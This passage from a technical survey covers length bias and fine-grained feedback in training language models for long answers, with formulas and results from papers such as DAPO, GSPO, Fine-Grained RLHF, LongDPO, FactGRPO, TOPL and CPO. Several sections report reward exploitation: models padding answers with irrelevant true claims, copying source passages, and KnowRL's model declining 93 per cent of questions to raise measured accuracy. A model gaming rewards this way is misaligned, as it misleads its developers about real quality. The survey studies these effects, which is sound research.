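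Averaging seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *DAPO*, pooling the tokens raised the score on a mathematics contest from 41 to 42 per cent, as one of a series of changes that together raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. Pooling also made training more stable. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO kept incorrect answers from growing steadily longer while maintaining accuracy.

### What GSPO changes

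Reinforcement-learning software often makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote them. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio, the text's new probability divided by its old one. It also *clips* the ratio, so that text stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, for example above 1.2 for text that training is making more probable.

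GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO use a separate ratio for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, argues that a reward for a whole response calls for a ratio for the whole response:

$$s = \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The root makes responses of different lengths comparable. If every token becomes 0.1 per cent more probable, the plain ratio is 1.11 for a 100-token response and 2.72 for a 1,000-token response, but $s$ is 1.001 for both.

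The root also brings the length problem back. *HISPO* (2026) works out the gradient and shows that the root puts a factor of $1/T$ in front of the sum over tokens. GSPO therefore starts from the same token weights as GRPO, 1/200 in a 200-token response and 1/2000 in a 2000-token response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the resulting bias is stronger in GSPO than in GRPO, where good and bad responses largely balance out. It links the difference to clipping, which removes many more tokens from the update when it applies to whole responses.

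| Method | Unit of the reward | Unit of the probability ratio | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole response | Token | Within each response, then over responses |
| DAPO | Whole response | Token | Over all tokens in the group |
| Dr. GRPO | Whole response | Token | Sum divided by a constant |
| GSPO | Whole response | Whole response | Within each response, then over responses |

Papers can use "sequence-level" for any of the three columns, and "GRPO" is ambiguous too. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with a ratio for the whole response, without taking the root or dividing by length.

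### Finding one error in 8,000 tokens

Most tests of reward models use responses of at most a few hundred tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four areas, a reward model picks the best of four responses, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored the responses on criteria written for each request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked that the one labelled best was clearly better than the others. In mathematics, the model compares a correct solution with an incorrect one.

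A 3-billion-parameter *classifier*, a reward model that outputs only a number, had the best overall score, at 74.9 per cent. GPT-4.1 reached 74.6 per cent when given all the responses together, but 53.1 per cent when it scored each one separately. Separate scoring often produced ties, which counted as failures.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long text, but their scores alone don't show this. The best classifier also got 74.9 per cent on RewardBench 2, which has shorter responses, and GPT-4.1 got 72.3. The chosen responses were also longer on average than the rejected ones in all five areas, so a bias towards length could raise a model's score. Huang and colleagues point out that detail is often a real merit in long answers.

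Their second experiment isolates length better. They had Gemini 2.5 write responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two copies of each. They inserted a factual error or harmful text into one copy and a harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the clean copy generally fell as the responses got longer, and was lowest for errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter classifier was much less sensitive to length but did best when the error was near the end.

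So whether a judge misses more errors in longer text depends on the kind of judge, at least for the two tested. But the classifier's steady accuracy may not help much in training. The two copies in the test differed only in the insertion, so a tiny difference in score was enough to pick the right one. Responses in a training batch differ in many ways, and those other differences can easily affect the score more than one false date does.

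### Preference training mostly changes the beginning

DPO gives every token of a response the same weight, but its effect is strongest near the start. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured the KL divergence between a DPO model and its starting model at each position over about 500 tokens. The divergence was high at first and then fell sharply.

They also trained on preference pairs after cutting both responses to the same fraction of their length. On one data set, a 2-billion-parameter reward model reached 75.9 per cent accuracy with full responses, 76.4 with the first 40 per cent and 69.9 with the first quarter. On another, accuracy was 72.2 per cent with the first half and 66.0 with full responses. A DPO model trained on first halves did about as well as one trained on full responses, with length-corrected win rates of 25.2 and 24.9 per cent.

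Readers may still care about the second half. A response that begins well probably tends to continue well, so its beginning predicts the quality of the rest. Cutting both responses to the same fraction also leaves the longer one longer, so the reward model can still use length as a clue. But a reward model can do well on these tests without learning anything from the later text, and such a model would miss a contradiction between the first page of a long report and the last.

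### When poor responses end early

Length also affects losses that train directly on preference pairs. If training makes every token 1 per cent more probable, the log-probability of a 100-token response rises by about 1 and that of a 1,000-token response by about 10. Some methods therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which is called *length normalization*. One of them, SimPO, also drops the starting model. Its loss is

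$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log p(y^- \mid x) - m\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the preferred response should win.

*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this creates a shortcut. The average log-probability per token tends to be lower in short responses, because text becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Suppose the tokens of a rejected response average −1.0 over the first 100 and −0.5 over the next 900. The whole response averages −0.55, but if it stopped after 100 tokens it would average −1.0. The loss falls when rejected responses have a lower average, so the model can reduce it by ending poor responses early, without learning what was wrong with them.

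Gupta and colleagues conjecture that length and predictability are linked, and support this with a trend they measured in two models. The shortcut must also work indirectly, because the responses in a stored pair have a fixed length. It could appear in the policy's answers to new prompts, or in later rounds of training on its own responses.

Their remedy adds a penalty on the probability of the token that ends a response:

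$$\lambda \, p(\text{end at } |y|) \cdot \max(0, L - |y|)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to preferred responses too, so it also discourages the model from ending a good short answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 60.3 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, but 52.2 per cent after a correction for length, so some of its advantage probably came from writing longer answers.

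### Remedies for answers over a thousand tokens

The most direct tests on very long responses come from mathematics. *DAPO* allowed up to 20,480 tokens and gradually lowered the reward above 16,384, so a response of 18,432 tokens lost half a point and one at the limit lost a full point. Leaving cut-off responses out of the update raised the contest score from 30 to 36 per cent, and the gradual penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. Both steps raised the score more than the change in averaging did, though the order of the changes may have affected the gains.

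Huang and colleagues tried training the judge on longer responses instead. They divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, while models that write out their verdicts tended to improve with longer training texts. They didn't use these reward models to train a policy.

The closest test for long prose is LongWriter-Zero's length score. It does not apply a flat penalty per token, but the policy still padded its texts.

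## Feedback on sentences, claims and single tokens

When one 20-token sentence in a 400-token response is false, scoring each sentence separately lets the update lower the probability of those 20 tokens and leave the other 380 alone.

Scoring each sentence also makes the error detectable from far fewer responses. When a false date lowered a long report's score by 0.01, its effect stood out only after 3,200 responses with the error and 3,200 without it. If a checker instead gives every sentence +1 or −1 for accuracy and is right 78 per cent of the time, false sentences average −0.56 and true ones +0.56. About five of each are then enough for the difference to stand out as clearly, however long the report is. This holds only if the checker's mistakes are random, because more data won't help if it always accepts a certain kind of false sentence.

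In practice, a sentence's score also affects the tokens just before it. With PPO, the software adds each score at the last token of its sentence, and a second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come. The weight on token $t$ in the general formula of Wang and colleagues is then roughly

$$c_t = \sum_{u=t}^{T} \lambda^{u-t}\left(r_u + V_{u+1} - V_u\right)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward at token $u$ and $V_u$ is the value model's prediction just before it. Each bracket measures how much better or worse things went than predicted. With $\lambda = 0.95$, an unexpected penalty at the end of a sentence counts for 36 per cent at the token 20 places earlier and for less than 1 per cent 100 places earlier. Tokens after the sentence get none of the blame.

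### Fine-Grained RLHF

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. They ran SFT on 1,000 reference answers, which average about 65 words across the data set. Annotators then marked the errors in about 3,350 of the model's answers, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to detect each type of error.

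| Error type | Unit | Annotator agreement (%) | Reward-model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83 | 69.6 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92 | 77.8 |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85 | 70.9 (on pairs) |

The annotators highlighted exact stretches of text, but two people seldom agreed on where an error began and ended. They mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained one, so Wu and colleagues used larger units. Annotators agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether an answer was missing information, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. They found 75 per cent of the answers incomplete, and two people labelling at random with that frequency would agree 62.5 per cent of the time.

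The first two reward models give each unit +1 or −1, and the third gives the whole answer a number. The reward at token $t$ combines them:

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) - \beta \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score of unit $j$ for error type $k$, $T_j^k$ is the position of that unit's last token, and $w_k$ is the weight of the error type. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A relevant sentence with no commas therefore gets a total reward of 0.8 if the factuality model classifies it as correct and −0.2 if not.

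For comparison, the same annotators ranked pairs of whole answers, and Wu and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on those preferences. In a human evaluation of 200 questions, the model trained on fine-grained feedback made fewer errors of fact and relevance. Its answers were more complete in 19.5 per cent of comparisons and less complete in 9.5 per cent. When annotators judged overall quality, however, it won 61 comparisons, lost 49 and tied 90, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

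The two methods differed in more than the unit of feedback. The preference-based reward model predicted held-out preferences only 57.2 per cent of the time, so it was a weaker guide than the three specialized models. Whether one sentence is true is also a more definite question than which of two flawed answers is better, so the benefit may come as much from the kind of question people were asked as from the unit of feedback.

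An experiment on toxic language comes closer to isolating the unit. The scorer for both versions was Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. The whole-response reward was $1 - P(y)$, where $P$ is the toxicity score. In the other version, each sentence got the fall in toxicity that it caused:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Summed over a response, these differences equal the score before the first sentence minus the final score. The two versions therefore give each text the same total reward, up to a constant, and differ in when the reward arrives. The highest toxicity among four samples, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-response rewards and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The texts had at most 48 tokens, and Wu and colleagues tuned the penalty for moving away from the starting model separately for each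 version, but this is still good evidence that placing the reward near the text that caused it helps.

The three rewards in the question-answering task also conflict with each other. The table shows the scores on the development questions when training left out one of the rewards. The first two scores are the percentages of units in which the reward models found no error.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
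|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers. This is predictable because the formula gives 0.5 for every additional true sentence, and copying is an easy way to write them. Without the factuality reward, answers became short, direct and often invented.

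Marking errors took about 6 minutes per question, the same as ranking answers, while writing a reference answer took about 15 minutes. But the annotators also saw a human-written reference. Their instructions counted background information as crucial if the reference used it, so some of the relevance and completeness labels measure agreement with the reference. Wu and colleagues included the reference to make the comparison with SFT fair, and say the method doesn't need one.

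### Step pairs for very long texts

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied finer feedback to texts of thousands of words. Its unit is a step of up to 2,048 tokens, many times longer than the complete answers in the previous experiment.

A tree search produces the training pairs. The model writes four candidates for the next step, and a 70-billion-parameter judge rates each from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The search then picks a candidate to continue, favoring high ratings and few previous visits, and the model writes four continuations of it. The tree is at most four levels deep.

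The software also keeps a list of facts from the steps it has already selected. Before accepting a new step, it finds the passages related to each fact and asks the judge whether they contradict that fact. At each level of the tree, the highest-rated candidate without a contradiction becomes the preferred step, and a randomly chosen alternative becomes the rejected one. If the preferred step is rated 2.5 or lower, the judge writes criticisms and the model rewrites the step using up to three of its suggestions.

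The loss is DPO with the text so far, $h$, added to the prompt:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(s^+ \mid x, h)}{p_0(s^+ \mid x, h)} - \beta \log \frac{p(s^- \mid x, h)}{p_0(s^- \mid x, h)}\right)$$

Both steps continue the same text, so a good introduction doesn't lose probability because a later section is poor. But every token within a step still gets the same weight.

Ping and colleagues collected pairs for 2,500 requests and compared the result with ordinary DPO, for which the model wrote four complete responses to each request. The table gives GPT-4o's quality scores, out of 100, for two models already trained to write long texts.

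| Training | Llama, all lengths | Llama, 4,000 words or more | Qwen, all lengths | Qwen, 4,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.1 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| DPO on whole responses | 85.7 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 |
| Step pairs without criticisms | 86.3 | 79.5 | 85.1 | 80.2 |
| Step pairs with criticisms | 88.3 | 85.1 | 88.5 | 85.4 |

LongDPO clearly beat ordinary DPO, especially on the longest texts, but nearly all of the improvement came from the criticisms. Without them, step pairs did about as well as whole-response pairs, so this experiment gives little evidence that the smaller unit helps by itself. Quality rose less when the model criticized its own steps than when the larger judge did. A useful comparison would be whole-response DPO in which the larger model also helps rewrite the preferred responses.

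Three student annotators also preferred the LongDPO texts to the starting models' texts, by at least 62 to 32 per cent on each of diversity, consistency and informativeness. The annotators agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, and they did not compare LongDPO with ordinary DPO.

### Turning claims into a reward

Methods for factual accuracy often score individual claims, because one sentence can contain several. "The hall opened in 1932 and seats 2,000 people" makes two claims, and either can be wrong. A language model extracts the claims, a search engine or database supplies evidence, and a second model call checks whether the evidence supports each claim.

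If a response has $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $S/T$. Precision alone rewards saying very little, so many methods also count the number of supported claims, up to some limit $K$:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

where $P$ is the precision. Another option, from the method FactGRPO, uses $S/(1 + T)$ as the main part of the reward. This grows slightly with the number of claims at a fixed precision. The table applies all three to made-up responses, with $K = 20$.

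| Response | Supported claims | Precision | $F_1@20$ | $S/(1+T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe claims | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| An informative answer | 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same answer plus 20 true but irrelevant claims | 32 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Counting supported claims with $F_1$ fixes the first problem but rewards padding. The last row still has the eight false claims, and the reader has to find the useful material among twice as many claims.

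In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained with FactGRPO for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model answered that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factuality part of the reward was 0.93. This version was trained without the relevance reward, but adding it would hardly have changed the total, since it contributes at most 0.1.

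A reward can also favour declining to answer. KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average reward for answering is $3p - 1$, so declining gets a higher reward whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 questions. Its accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, as its developers had reported, but the metric excluded questions that the model declined. The share it declined had risen from 10 to 93 per cent, and its number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

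### Five factuality methods on equal terms

The original studies of these methods used different models, data and metrics. Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce five of the methods in their original settings, but could not fully reproduce any. FLAME, which runs DPO on pairs ranked partly by claim precision, did improve accuracy over standard DPO, but its win rate for helpfulness was 38 per cent, compared with 51 in the original paper. Some of the gap may come from the substitutes used for FLAME's unreleased reward models.

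They then trained all five on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them with the same claim checker. The table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns exclude irrelevant claims.

| Method | Claims per response | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims (%) | $F_1@20$, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 |
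| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it learned from short answers and writes biographies of about three words. Apart from this, the only significant improvement is FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column, which disappears if $K$ is 23 instead of 20. On a second set of long answers, none of the methods improved significantly on the original model.

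This seriously challenges the published gains, but it doesn't show that claim-level rewards can't work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, updating a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and its reward barely changed. Its developers had reported that precision on biographies rose from 26 to 47 per cent, and we can't tell from such a short run whether that is right.

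The best positive result comes from FactAlign, which trains on whole responses and individual sentences labelled good or bad. Compared with its starting model, the published version made 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims and 6 per cent more supported ones, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. But when Amatya and colleagues trained a small model with the method, leaving out the general preference data that FactAlign's developers had mixed in, $F_1$ fell.

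They also conclude that models exploit the reward by adding irrelevant claims. A model could do this, since FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of such claims in a response. However, 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained them, the lowest share among the methods that write at length, which ranged from 36 to 46 per cent. The short FactGRPO run therefore doesn't show that training made the model pad more.

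The checker adds a lot of noise. Two runs on the same response extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the methods. Two human annotators labelled 300 claims to audit the checker. Where they agreed, it was right on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A policy trained on these verdicts would often lose reward for true statements, particularly on obscure subjects where a search finds little evidence.

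### Learning token scores from rankings

A score for every token would locate errors more precisely still. On-policy distillation gets such scores from a teacher's probabilities, but preferences between whole responses can supply them too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, train a model to give each token a reward between 0 and 1, so that the combined rewards put several responses in the right order. With two responses and a plain sum, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with

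$$r(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Summing the token rewards favours longer responses because all the rewards are positive. A 150-token response with an average reward of 0.5 gets 75, while a better 100-token response with an average of 0.6 gets only 60. So Yang and colleagues also tried the average, a soft minimum and a soft maximum. The average worked best for summaries. The soft maximum worked worst because it lets a few high-reward tokens dominate, and a good summary needs more than a couple of keywords.

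For summarization, they then ran SFT on reference summaries, weighting each token's loss by its learned reward. This beat both plain SFT and PPO on overlap with the references. In an ablation, they replaced the token rewards with a single reward for the whole text. Most of the advantage over earlier methods disappeared, and training became less stable. On some data sets, the results were worse than those of the earlier methods.

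This supports the finer unit, but the token scores in the summarization experiment still depend on reference answers. The rankings came from METEOR, a metric that compares a text with a reference, and the policy still copied reference tokens. A ranking of whole texts also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among tokens. If a response ranks lower because of a false date, a low reward on the date explains the ranking, but so do slightly lower rewards on every token. Only patterns across many responses can distinguish these explanations.

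In a 2025 update, Yang and colleagues report that token-level rewards also helped an 8-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. It scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 36.6 with one reward per response. But their later method rewards short, meaningful segments because they came to consider single tokens too small.

Two methods from 2024 also get finer-grained feedback from ordinary preference pairs. *T-REG* prompts a language model in contrasting ways to produce its own token rewards, which guide how DPO distributes its response-level signal across tokens. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* trains a reward model to turn a worse response into a better one, so that the differences between the two texts show what to change. Neither needs extra human labels, but both depend on how well a model can judge or rewrite the text.

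### Labelling and correcting single tokens

If a program inserts the errors, it knows exactly where they are. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, use this for summaries. Their method, TOPL, starts from accurate summaries into which a language model has inserted errors, such as "October" in place of "November". Each token gets a label $z_t$, which is 0 inside an inserted error and 1 elsewhere. The model predicts the probability $q_t$ that a token is good, and training minimizes

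$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[z_t \log q_t + (1 - z_t)\log(1 - q_t)\right]$$

In the hall example, "large" and "big" would both count as good tokens, while an inserted "1923" would count as bad. The method does not penalize a synonym for differing from the reference's word.

After training, Huang and colleagues discard the part that predicts the labels but keep the changes to the rest of the network, and the model writes summaries as usual. Surprisingly, this works even though the model has only learned to recognize errors. They attribute this to the updates detecting signs of an error in the network's internal activations and shifting those activations towards accurate text.

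On 11 data sets that differed from the training data, TOPL had the best average factuality score across three models, though not the best score on every model. A version trained on the same summaries, but with a single label for each one, did not bring similar benefits, so the location of the errors mattered. TOPL also beat several other methods that use token-level signals, so the choice of loss matters too.

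Inserted errors may be easier to recognize than the model's own. The tests also involve summaries, which can be checked for accuracy against the source document. A separate language model scored the factuality of the results.

In *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people correct the model's real errors. An annotator reads a response up to the first inappropriate token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most probable candidates or types one. The software deletes everything after that point and the model continues from the correction. This repeats until the response is good enough.

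In a small study, three annotators used this tool, ordinary editing and a ranking of four responses on 21 image-description tasks:

| Method | Median time (seconds) | Mean time (seconds) | Tasks with an acceptable answer (%) | Preference pairs per task | Perplexity of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token correction | 330 | 516 | 100 | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| Editing by hand | 681 | 711 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.60 |
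| Ranking four responses | 336 | 684 | 52 | 6 | 1.16 |

The model's unedited answers had a perplexity of 1.17, so the corrected ones stayed very close to its own writing. In production, the model wrote 97.0 per cent of the tokens in accepted responses, and annotators typed only 0.9 per cent. Correcting the first mistake also saves work later, because the continuation tends to be consistent with the correction. If an annotator changes 1923 to 1932, the model is less likely to get the hall's age wrong in the next paragraph.

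These figures describe the annotation work, not how well a model writes after training on the annotations. The time savings are rough estimates because they come from 21 tasks.

### Costs and sources of noise

| Feedback | Labels needed | Likely source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Error marks (Fine-Grained RLHF) | About 6 minutes of human work per question | Reward models that are right 70 to 78 per cent of the time |
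| Step pairs (LongDPO) | Ratings and criticisms from a large judge | The judge's tastes; large steps |
| Claim checks | Several model calls, plus a search for each claim | Missing evidence; unstable lists of claims |
| Token rewards learned from rankings | Rankings of whole responses | Uncertain division of credit among tokens |
| Inserted errors (TOPL) | Errors written by a language model | Errors unlike the model's own |
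| Token corrections (onPanda) | About 5.5 minutes of human work per task (median) | Judgments about which token went wrong first |

The times come from different tasks, so they don't show that correcting tokens is faster than marking errors. Finer-grained feedback doesn't necessarily require more human work. Marking errors took no longer than ranking whole answers, and token rewards learned from rankings need no other labels.

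Human feedback works better on sentences than on tokens, because people agree more often on which sentence is wrong than on which words are. Token labels make more sense for inserted errors, whose positions are already known. A sentence or claim seems a sensible unit for facts in a long response, because it is small enough to isolate an error and large enough for someone to check.

### Faults that belong to no sentence

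Coherence, structure and completeness are properties of the whole text, so feedback on single sentences can miss them. This is less of a problem for coherence, because a judge that sees the whole essay can mark the later of two contradictory sentences as the error. LongDPO's list of earlier facts makes this possible for texts too long to check all at once.

Omissions are harder to mark. If an essay on the fall of the Roman Republic leaves out the army, each sentence can be accurate and relevant, and no particular token is wrong. When TOPL's training data omits a fact, there is no token to label. An onPanda annotator can type in the missing point, but first has to decide where it belongs. Omissions are also common, and annotators in the Fine-Grained RLHF study found something missing in three-quarters of the answers. Wu and colleagues therefore scored completeness over the whole response,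 and answers were less complete when they trained without that reward.

Poor structure raises the same difficulty. An essay can present its causes in a confusing order even if each paragraph would be fine in a different position. Adding up paragraph scores would miss this unless the judge also considers the order.

A developer who combines local scores for facts with a score for the whole response, as Fine-Grained RLHF does, has to choose the weights. In that study, lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average length from 75 to 110 and made the answers more complete but less relevant. Neither setting is correct in itself. Whole-response preferences are noisier, but they let readers decide how much a missing cause matters compared with a false date.

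## What models pick up from the answers they imitate

SFT raises the probability of everything in a reference answer. If a reference gives the hall's date correctly, but in a dry style and with one clumsy sentence, training pushes the model towards all three. Most of the feedback methods above start from a model that has already gone through SFT, so the model has picked up habits from the references before it receives any reward.

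### References worse than the model's own answers

SFT pushes the model towards the reference even when the model's own answer is better.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, checked how often this happens in translation. They took about 2,000 sentences in each of ten language directions from FLORES-200, a respected data set of human translations, and translated them with GPT-4 and ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They then compared the results using two rating models that score translations without a reference. The table gives the scores from one of these two models.

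| Translation | Into English, score | Into English, beats reference (%) | From English, score | From English, beats reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.3 | – | 87.9 | – |
| ALMA | 88.3 | 73 | 85.6 | 42 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 79 | 87.3 | 49 |

The other rating model preferred the machine translations less often, 54 to 60 per cent of the time for translations into English and 35 to 38 per cent for translations from English.

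The direction of translation matters because the English sentences in FLORES-200 are the originals, and professional translators wrote the versions in other languages. When a model translates into English, the reference is therefore the original sentence and the model's input is a translation. Xu and colleagues give an example about Haiti's electoral council, the CEP. The English reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which probably means that Martelly had appointed five councils. The Chinese version says that he was selected for the council for the fifth time, and both models translated that. Xu and colleagues fault the reference for not spelling out the council's name, but the models' sentences are probably false.

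For translation from English, the references really are human translations, and they scored slightly higher on average than either model's output. Even there, the models' output scored higher than the reference on more than a third of the sentences, so SFT would often have trained the models towards a worse answer.

Xu and colleagues then trained ALMA on the best and worst of the three translations of each sentence. Their loss drops the starting model from DPO and adds the SFT loss on the preferred translation:

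$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log p(y^- \mid x)\right) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

They compared this method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), with plain DPO and with SFT on the preferred translations alone. The scores below are from the same rating model, on separate test sentences.

| Translation | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.1 | 83.5 |
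| ALMA before this training | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| ALMA with SFT on preferred translations | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| ALMA with DPO | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| ALMA with CPO | 82.4 | 85.7 |

Replacing flawed references with the best available translations helped SFT only slightly when translating into English and not at all when translating from English, so reference quality was not the only thing limiting SFT. Training on comparisons between good and bad translations wasn't enough either, since DPO made the model slightly worse. CPO needed both parts of its loss, and adding the SFT part to DPO also brought large gains, possibly because it stops preferred answers from becoming less probable, as they can under DPO.

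The rating models that scored the results had also chosen the training pairs, but when only one of them chose the pairs, the other's scores rose about as much. Four bilingual people also rated 400 pairs of translations from Chinese. They scored the CPO version higher 37.5 per cent of the time and the original ALMA higher 22.2 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. They did not rate the SFT version.

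### Is the reference a ceiling?

Xu and colleagues write that SFT inherently limits a model to the quality of its training data, but an earlier experiment on news summaries shows that a model can exceed that quality.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, took 100 articles from each of two standard data sets. Nobody wrote the references in these sets as summaries of the kind a reader would ask for. In CNN/DailyMail they are bullet points from the websites, and in XSum they are the opening sentences of BBC articles. Three people rated each summary. These are the results for XSum, with coherence and relevance on a scale from 1 to 5:

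| Summary | Faithful to the article (%) | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five references in the prompt | 77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

Pegasus's summaries did better on all three criteria than the references it had learned from. If each reference has a different flaw, the model's most probable text can leave most of them out. Flaws that many references share are harder to avoid. An article's opening sentence often contains details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so training a model to produce that sentence from the rest of the article rewards it for adding details that aren't in the source. Pegasus's summaries were unfaithful to the article 43 per cent of the time.

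Instruct Davinci, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, picked up the same fault from only five examples in its prompt, without being trained on them. Its summaries became more coherent but less faithful.

Zhang and colleagues also paid freelance writers for new summaries, and raters judged these about equal to Instruct Davinci's. The original references therefore scored low because of where they came from, not because of the limits of human writers. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the original references with summaries by language models. Instruct Davinci and the GPT-4 of 2023 are now old models, so references that were slightly better than their answers may well be worse than a current model's answers.

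### Facts the model does not know

A reference can also include facts that its writer knew but the model hasn't learned. Suppose it says that the hall opened in 1932, but the hall never appeared in the model's training data and the model treats 50 years as equally likely. If the model always names a year, each year has a probability of 0.02, and the loss on "1932" is 3.91. If it answers "I don't know" 90 per cent of the time, each year has a probability of only 0.002, and the loss rises to 6.21. The loss therefore rewards the model for naming a year, even though that year will be wrong 98 per cent of the time. The model may learn only that an answer should contain a date.

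This is a long-standing conjecture about why language models *hallucinate*, or state false things as fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of unfamiliar facts with short questions, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and sorted the known facts by how reliably the model's most probable answer was correct.

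They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Stopping after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on development questions peaked, left most of them unlearned and did little harm. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training data, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A straight line fitted the results well:

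$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned to answer, each divided by the size of the training set. On relations that did not occur in training, the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. Learning unfamiliar facts about where places are can therefore also make the model's answers about who founded a company less accurate.

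The next table compares training on a single kind of fact. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Reliably known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

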